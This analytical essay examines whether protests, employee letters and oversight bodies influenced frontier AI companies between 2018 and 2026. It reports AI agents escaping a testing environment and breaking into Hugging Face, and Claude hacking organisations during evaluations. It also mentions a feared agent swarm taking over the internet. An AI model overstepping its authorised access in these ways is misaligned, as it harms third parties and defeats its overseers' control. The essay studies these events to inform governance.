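3. Bearable cost: acting won't lose them more than they are willing to lose, such as a job, a fortune in shares or the company's lead over its rivals.

A junior researcher who fears extinction may have no say over the next training run, which may be up to an executive who thinks the fear is silly. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute was not a response to protest, but any director considering whether to halt a training run is likely to remember it.

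Outside pressure can help sympathetic insiders by giving them arguments or by adding urgency to a problem that would otherwise wait. It can also let a frightened manager propose a delay to protect the company's reputation, without having to admit the fear.

The same pressure can make agreement look like giving in. If a crowd is demanding a pause, an executive who was already considering one may put it off, because colleagues and investors would think the crowd had won and expect it to make more demands. A movement that frightens staff will be even less effective.

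### Drug companies and chief executives

In *From Streets to Suites* (2009), Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas used case histories of six German drug companies to explain why the companies differed in how they took up genetic engineering, even though all six faced the same anti-biotechnology movement in the 1980s. Protest made investment in the technology look less certain, but the effect on each company depended on its internal politics, including how strong the technology's supporters were and how committed the senior managers were. A movement could therefore change a company's decisions without negotiating with it, by weakening one side of an existing argument among its managers.

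Six companies are too few to separate the effect of protest from that of everything else in German politics at the time. Insiders can also support or oppose a campaign. The German protests worked against the people inside the companies who championed biotechnology, and a frontier AI developer has many more champions of AI than a drug company had of genetic engineering.

In *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure for Social Activists* (2014), Forrest Briscoe, M. K. Chin and Donald Hambrick found that employees of large American companies were more likely to form lesbian and gay staff groups under a liberal chief executive. They used chief executives' political donations to measure how liberal each one was. Staff probably take the boss's politics as a sign of how the company will treat them, so a sympathetic executive can, without doing anything, make it easier for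 them to speak up. The study can't fully rule out that liberal executives tend to run companies whose staff were more likely to organise anyway.

### Project Maven

In 2018, AI researchers showed how much power they had. Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, became public in March. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract in October.

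*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes successes like this to a shared culture and to bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it doesn't agree while avoiding or withstanding harm oneself. AI researchers had bargaining power because there were so few of them. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did.

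Maven fits the three conditions well. Thousands of employees saw merit in the demand. Because they were hard to replace, they had influence over the managers who could decide. The contract was also small by Google's standards, so giving it up would cost the company little.

Outsiders had helped make the arguments against autonomous weapons familiar by 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons eventually gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. Because researchers were scarce, outsiders could also put direct pressure on an institution by refusing to work with it. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

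The victory at Google was narrow and did not last. In August 2018 staff learned about Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and had to organise again. Two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" in an email that Belfield quotes. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025, less than seven years after pledging not to build AI for weapons, Google removed the pledge from its principles.

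### Whether researchers still have that power

The companies still compete for talent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he uses this to change how rival companies behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

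If this is right, a campaign that persuaded even a few dozen sought-after candidates could matter more than a march of thousands. But Amodei gives no examples, and the story helps him justify building frontier AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

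Most other changes since 2018 have favoured management. By LinkedIn's count, OpenAI had more than 10,000 employees in July 2026 and Anthropic more than 5,500, so a typical resignation matters less. Google fired dozens of workers in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, which suggests that its managers were probably not very worried about another protest like the one over Project Maven. Employees who own shares in their company also lose money if slower development lowers its value.

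The biggest change is that AI systems now do much of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, said that he wrote his own code a year earlier and now writes none. People who can direct these systems well may be more valuable than ever for a while, but a company that needs fewer researchers to train its next model has less to fear if some of them leave.

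Speaking out is also risky for employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for protection when they criticise their companies over AI risk. "Broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns," they wrote, The Hill reported. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

### The employees' letter

Two years later, a much larger group made a demand that their employers would also support. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing the Frontier" warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development,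 but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from that day, shows 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Within a day there were more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

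Nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind, according to a count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. The order fits Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick's work, since Anthropic's chief executive had signed, but Anthropic has also spent years hiring people who worry about AI risk, which may explain its higher share.

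Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so signing it was hardly an act of defiance for the company's employees and probably carried little risk. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

Of the three conditions, the letter addressed what a company would lose by slowing down. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so even a chief executive who wants to slow down would lose ground to competitors by doing so. The signatories wanted governments to make it possible for all the companies to slow down together. Stop the AI Race's demand for a conditional promise addressed the same problem.

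### What the signatories say moved them

Seventy signatories added public comments, which are the best available evidence of why they signed. Many wrote about the speed of progress, often as they had seen it at work. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace a shock. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of his team's work every month. Others worried about competition between companies or with China.

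Only one of the 70, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, named that month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None credited an outside campaign.

The commenters' silence about protesters is only weak evidence that the protests didn't influence them. They were trying to persuade Washington, and crediting people who block their office doors would not have helped. People also often forget where they first heard an argument. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, mentioned that Hassabis had publicly supported being able to slow down. If Michaël Trazzi's hunger strike helped make Hassabis open to a conditional pause, it may have influenced Chan through him, but she would have no way of knowing, and nobody has shown that it did.

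The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise the letter. They worked with insiders, so this is evidence for cooperation more than for confrontation. But an organisation can do both. Encode had publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and hundreds of OpenAI employees still signed the letter.

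### The incidents and the pauses

The incidents of summer 2026 are a more obvious cause. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

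OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

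The scope and timing of OpenAI's pause suggest that it was responding to the Hugging Face attack rather than to protesters. OpenAI stopped only the work that could lead to another break-in, and restarted it as it secured each environment. A company that wanted to placate protesters would have announced something closer to their demand. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, telling reporters that everything the company was doing was meant "to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". Campaigners had been asking OpenAI to pause for more than three years, and it paused this work within weeks of the attack.

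Anthropic's first pause followed the same pattern. On 31 August, the company announced that it had halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also built a system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and alerts a person. The Russian site iXBT summarised the announcement in *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

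The incidents explain the pauses better than they explain the letter. On 4 June, more than six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic's Joe Carlsmith explained his signature by linking to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March. The letter was also probably not written in a week, since staff and managers at several rival companies accepted its text. The attack may have made people more willing to sign, but many of them already agreed with the letter.

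In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. AI had begun to speed up its own improvement that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement including authoritarian states.

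Amodei mentioned the campaigners' idea only to reject its early version. Pausing "made little sense" in 2023, he wrote, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He would have reason to play down any influence the protesters had, since admitting it would look like surrender, but his argument is consistent. Someone who thinks extra time is useful only once there are capable models to study would have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported slowing down in 2026, even without the protests.

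### The delay of November 2026

Judging by timing, the campaigners seem most likely to have had influence in November. Ban RSI rallied outside Anthropic on the 19th, and Elliot Callender began his hunger strike there around the 23rd. On the 30th, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November and had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, as a safeguard against recursive self-improvement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

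But Anthropic was using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to set up new computing systems that make its models harder to steal. It probably didn't plan all that and prepare an essay of more than 4,000 words on legislation in the week after Callender stopped eating. In September, Amodei had also named recursive self-improvement as his first concern. The protests could have affected the date or the emphasis, but showing that they did more would require evidence from inside the company.

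### Commercial and political interest

Many critics thought commercial interest was a simpler explanation for the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. The company had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. The leading company loses least if everyone slows down together, and a warning that its product may be too powerful is also a sort of advertisement. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among people's interpretations of the essay.

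OpenAI had political reasons to support the letter. Altman was already discussing the pace of AI development with White House officials, and a company that expects regulation gains more by helping to write it than by opposing it.

Self-interest explains the letter and the essay quite well, because neither required much sacrifice, but it explains the pauses less well. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its frontier research, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing bill for the activity it covers. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its flotation, too late to help sell the new shares. A wish to secure the money first could explain why it didn't announce the delay earlier, but not why it accepted what Amodei called "costly delays" at all.

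The incidents therefore best explain the summer pauses, although commercial and political interests did much to shape how the companies presented them. The letter resulted more from what researchers were seeing at work and from the nonprofits that helped organise it.

A rough comparison supports the same conclusion. The March 2026 protest march stopped at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the letter, and both companies paused some training after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing from the list, and no similar pause was reported there, although Elon Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". The three companies faced the same protesters but differed in their staff and in what their models had done, though three cases are too few to settle the matter.

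The campaigns may still have had an effect that is much harder to detect. Axios observed that calls for a slowdown had come mainly from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres before the founders and chief scientists took them up. Three years of campaigning had made a pause a familiar idea, so people who wanted one when OpenAI's agents escaped already had a name for it. But many insiders had worried about losing control of AI long before PauseAI existed, and the campaigners had learned many of their arguments from these insiders.

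### Whether confrontation puts staff off

Some people in AI safety think blockades and accusations alienate the staff most likely to help. The wording of the letter gives this some support. Its drafters used the word "pacing" and avoided campaigners' words such as "pause" and "shutdown". Mowshowitz, who would have liked a stronger text, thought far fewer people would have signed if it had said "stop". Vie McCoy of OpenAI called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

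McCoy objects to the demand to stop, though, and would presumably have given the same answer had it been politely worded. Other signatories went further than the letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's goal of building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Jacob Coxon also signed, before he left Anthropic.

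After three years of marches, blockades and hunger strikes, more than a thousand employees still signed on, by name or at least by employer, to a concern that the protesters share. The protests had not kept these employees from raising the subject. More might have signed without the protests, but nobody appears to have asked the employees who didn't sign whether the protests put them off.

### Whether sympathetic staff change anything

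The opposite complaint is that safety-minded insiders make a company look responsible while it carries on as before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, was glad the letter existed but accused it of understating the danger by describing a technology that he thinks could wipe out humanity as a promising one that needs some extra care.

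Anthropic's record partly supports the complaint. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having fully done so, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

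Five months later Kaplan signed the letter. This was consistent with his earlier objection, which was to pausing alone, but his case shows that sympathy can achieve little when acting on it requires too great a sacrifice. He saw the merit of a pause and had as much power over the decision as almost anyone, but the company still withdrew the promise.

Insiders seem to have more influence over smaller decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU. This was a real and costly change in conduct, but it came after a summer of break-ins had made such concerns hard to dismiss.

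The promise to admit outside evaluators has had more mixed results. Anthropic made it in September, and OpenAI followed. By December both companies had let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reported that neither gave them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

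## Regulators and other bodies that can act on a complaint

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access on terms the companies chose, and no outsider could require better ones. A campaign group can't inspect a model, fine its developer or stop a release, but it can complain to a body that has the authority to do so.

The group collects evidence, compares it with a rule or a promise, and publicises the gap. An oversight body then decides whether to act. If the company expects to lose, it may give way before the body has done anything, so a campaign can succeed without a ruling. How seriously the company takes the complaint depends on three properties of the body:

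1. Standard: there is a rule or promise clear enough to judge the company's conduct against.
2. Power: the body can make the company produce documents, pay, change or stop.
3. Willingness: the people in charge want to use that power, in this case and against this company.

A body that lacks any one of these is weak, even if it is strong in the others. The power to impose a heavy fine has little effect if no official will bring the case, and even an eager official can do little about a promise that nobody can enforce. Campaigners can help with the standard by showing exactly which sentence the company broke, and publicity can make an elected official more willing to act. Campaigners can seldom give a body more power, which normally comes from a legislature.

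### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson said more information was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) found that Google had still published nothing. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

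The first model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model, appeared 22 days after the release. An update on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its Seoul commitment to assess risk before release, and the letter of its commitment to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in testing. The second accusation is stronger because Google would not tell reporters whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been involved. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for the explanation, so Google could argue that it was merely late.

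PauseAI gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The PauseAI event page lists 129 people as having attended, although that may be a count of registrations, and Transformer put the crowd at a few dozen. The protesters had three demands, which PauseAI (2025) set out in advance:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
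- It should name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, and say when they did so.

All three are cheap compared with a pause.

The obvious body to complain to was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs AISI. On 24 June, before the protest, a parliamentarian asked whether the department would raise the commitments with Google. On 2 July, the department was asked for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's new safety framework, but she did not say whether Google had complied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The government had no legal power to enforce the commitments, which set a loose standard, and it seemed to have little wish to try.

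On 29 August PauseAI UK repeated the three demands in an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Its 63 signatories were 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Fourteen of 650 MPs is far short of a majority for a new law, but the signatories included a former defence secretary and members of more than ten parties, which made the letter hard to dismiss as the work of a fringe.

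Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The company also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among its outside testers, and that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

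This disclosure is the best evidence that the letter achieved something. Google had avoided the question for months, then answered it when a reporter asked about the letter, which 60 politicians had signed. The answer also gave PauseAI UK a better complaint than its original one, because a government tester who gets a model after the public does can't warn anyone before the release.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". They also named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. A safety report was available in time for The Stack to quote it in its launch coverage, even though Google still called the model a preview.

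| Demand in the letter | What Google had done by the release of Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Count public access as deployment | Published a safety report at the launch of a preview, apparently without adopting the definition |
| Publish a timetable for future reports | Nothing apparent |
| Name the testers and give dates | Named several testers but gave no dates |

This table omits early access for AISI, which PauseAI UK links to the letter, because the letter did not ask for it. The signatories wanted Google to say who tested its models and when. They also quoted Google's promise to test before deployment, so early access fits the spirit of the complaint, but it was not strictly a concession. The disclosure was also less complete than the announcement suggests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers only to "the third party evaluator(s)" in its discussion of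 chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The early access has several other possible explanations. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, and UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also describes two years of collaboration. If early access was the usual practice, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a rushed exception, and Google would have resumed it without any letter. Google's rivals were also promoting their cooperation. Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised voluntary testing with the institute on 6 October.

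Google also had business with the British government. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which came out three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" for departments and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The two sides had presumably been negotiating for some time, and a company hoping to supply schools and ministries has a good reason to cooperate with the government's testers. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, so it gives AISI no new powers.

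Google's reporting had also started to improve before the letter. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, and Willison (2025) linked to it that day. The letter can't explain that improvement, but the June protest or the bad press in April could. Trazzi's September hunger strike came between the letter and Gemini 3 Pro, so its timing fits just as well as the letter's. But early testing matches the letter's complaint much more closely than it matches Trazzi's demand for a conditional pause.

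A list of the models that AISI had received before release since 2023 would best show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusual. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked for similar information about the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely on what companies choose to announce.

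Narayan's answer is also relevant to AISI's independence. In December, Fortune (2025) raised the concern that AISI might struggle to stay objective about a company that was now its research partner. William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer that directly, but said that no money would change hands and that the joint research would be public. Even without a partnership, an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

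PauseAI UK had picked Google partly because it was nearby. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME he was worried about other companies too. By then xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety report, which was worse than publishing one late, but British politicians have less influence over a company in California. Miller concluded that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation.

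### OpenAI's restructuring

Groups campaigning over OpenAI's legal structure could appeal to officials with much more power. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. From 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept shares in the company but would no longer have controlled it.

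Two coalitions asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. One, made up of dozens of California nonprofits and foundations, feared that OpenAI would underpay the public for assets built up under a charity. The other, Not For Private Gain, published an open letter in April 2025 whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in control because it alone had a legal duty to put the mission before investors.

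Under charity law, an organisation can't simply divert charitable assets to private benefit, so the attorneys general had a standard to apply. They could demand documents and go to court to stop the deal. They were also willing to act. Kathleen Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California had both begun making inquiries before the April letter appeared.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general's offices. The final terms followed on 28 October:

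- The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The foundation received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if its value rises enough.
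- OpenAI promised to stay in California and to give notice of major changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than a voluntary commitment because OpenAI agreed to them with officials who can take it to court. But the coalitions also lost a lot. The old structure capped investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to the nonprofit, while the new one has no cap. When the deal closed, nearly all the foundation directors, who are supposed to overrule the company when necessary, also sat on the company's board.

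It is hard to say how much the coalitions contributed, because many others were pressing OpenAI in the same direction. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its change of purpose, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which made a low valuation difficult to defend. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports that people had died after long conversations with ChatGPT. The reported deaths could explain the safety terms about as well as the April letter could.

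OpenAI was also short of time, because SoftBank, its largest new investor, could cut back its funding if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. Jennings and Bonta could therefore do OpenAI serious harm by taking longer to decide, even without winning a lawsuit, which gave the company a strong reason to settle.

The attorneys general would have reviewed the deal even without a coalition. The campaigners can more plausibly claim some influence over what the officials asked for. Former employees could explain what the nonprofit's control had meant in practice, and legal scholars could explain why losing it might be unlawful. OpenAI's own thanks to "civic leaders" is weak evidence of this influence, since a company can easily thank people who didn't affect the outcome. OpenAI's lawyers also took the critics seriously enough to subpoena several groups that had opposed the company,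 including Encode and the Midas Project, and ask about their funding as part of its defence against Musk.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

The Midas Project's next complaint also fell within Bonta's authority. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). Only the attorney general can sue under those provisions, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade him to act.

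OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. It was the first model the company treated as posing a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project says that this classification should have triggered special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

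The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over whether high cyber risk was enough on its own to require the framework's extra safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that the safeguards are necessary only if high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. Fortune reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

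OpenAI's reading has some merit, because a model that can write an attack but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to go rogue than one that can do both. But the company published its clarification of the rule when it released the model, and it should have settled the rule's meaning earlier. If a developer can resolve every ambiguity in its own favour on release day, the law requires little of it beyond carefully worded rules.

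Under SB 53, each company writes the standard that the state then holds it to, so a developer with a vague framework is harder to catch in a violation than one with a precise framework. A strict attorney general could therefore end up punishing the companies that promised the most. The attorney general could also use an early case to show that vagueness is no defence. Either outcome would be more useful to other developers than another exchange of statements.

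Bonta's office does not appear to have taken any public action over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. That doesn't show that it rejected the complaint, since prosecutors often investigate in private, sometimes for years. In 2025, the attorneys general, including Bonta, could hold up the restructuring OpenAI wanted, which had some of the same critics. But GPT-5.3-Codex was already on sale and could stay on sale unless the office acted.

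The possible penalty was also small. The maximum fine was $1 million, and OpenAI might spend more than that on lawyers contesting it. An official finding that OpenAI had broken an AI safety law would hurt more, because customers and other regulators could cite it. The state therefore has more power than the maximum fine suggests, if officials use it.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has been more willing to go to court. According to Fortune (2026), he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and endangering children, and called the suit the first of its kind by a state. In his complaint, he relies on Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices and asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct in the state and to hold Altman personally liable. The allegations have not been proven.

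Uthmeier brought the Florida suit over a chatbot under an old consumer law with a broad standard, so he did not need a new AI law. California has a law written for frontier AI, but there is no public case there over GPT-5.3-Codex. Politics surely matters, since both states elect their attorneys general and a suit about children is easier to explain to voters than one about the phrase "in conjunction with". A watchdog might do better complaining to an official who wants a case than to the one with the most relevant statute.

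### Data centres and planning authorities

Opponents of data centres have put their case to hundreds of officials with the power to reject a project. In the United States, a company often needs a local council or planning board to rezone land or grant a permit before it can build a data centre. Few opponents mention AI safety, but frontier developers need data centres to train and run their models.

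Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, has tried to measure the effect. Its first report found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. It put the total at $156 billion for 2025 and about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The first two periods overlap, so adding the three figures would count some projects twice.

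Of the $64 billion in projects counted as "blocked or delayed", $18 billion was blocked, meaning that officials rejected the project or the developer withdrew. The other $46 billion, or 72%, was delayed and may still go ahead. The totals also use the announced cost of the whole project, so postponing a hearing by three months can add a billion dollars to the count while costing the developer far less. Some projects that run into protests also lack a power connection or a tenant, so whether the neighbours stopped them is a matter of judgement.

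Even when a local government rejects a data centre outright, the developer may still pursue it outside that government's jurisdiction. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the project outside the city limits.

The board of Saline Township in Michigan had the power to refuse a data centre, and in September 2025 it voted against rezoning farmland for one. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township was small and couldn't easily pay for a long lawsuit, so it settled within weeks and allowed the project. The site then became part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build data centres.

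These bodies, too, can act only on the grounds their legal standard allows. Planning law lets a board consider traffic, noise, water and the character of an area. If a board refused a permit because superintelligence might kill everyone, a court would probably overturn the decision. An AI safety group could help residents write a better objection about groundwater, but it couldn't get a ruling on its own complaint about superintelligence. The most powerful bodies that campaigners have found are therefore of little direct use to PauseAI or Stop AI.

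### Whether power matters more than militancy

The four campaigns suggest that results depend more on the body's powers than on how militant the campaigners are:

| Campaign | Standard | Power | Willingness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A loosely worded voluntary promise | None to compel | Low | Some disclosure, and early access with a disputed cause |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Charity law | Could sue to stop the deal | High | Nonprofit control and safety terms, but no cap on returns |
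| GPT-5.3-Codex | The company's own framework | Fines, after a lawsuit | Unclear | No public action |
| Data centres | Planning law | Could refuse permission | Varies by place | Some refusals, many delays |

The table can't test the claim about militancy because none of the four campaigns was especially militant. All of them relied mostly on lawful protest, letters, complaints and attending meetings. They are also all well known, and a complaint that an official quietly ignored would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

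Two American nuclear power stations that both attracted mass civil disobedience offer a better comparison. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Two years later, about 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham on Long Island and police arrested around 600. Seabrook started commercial operation in 1990, but Shoreham never did, because the local county refused to help plan an evacuation and New York's governor backed the county and eventually agreed to a deal to close the plant.

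New Hampshire's governors wanted the Seabrook nuclear plant, but nearby Massachusetts delayed its licence for years by refusing to cooperate on evacuation. Similar tactics had very different results at Seabrook and Shoreham, and the positions of state and local governments explain much of the difference. Long Island, where Shoreham was built, is also unusually hard to evacuate, which helped the plant's opponents. The protests may have made officials more willing to oppose the plants, in which case both militancy and official power contributed to the results.

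Europe's privacy regulators offer a case closer to AI. In June 2024 the Austrian group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries against Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Within about ten days, and without a blockade, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which can impose very large fines. Meta started the training about a year later, after making changes, so noyb won a delay.

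Strong regulators can also make campaigners look unnecessary. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority, acting on its own initiative after a data leak, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with age checks and clearer privacy notices.

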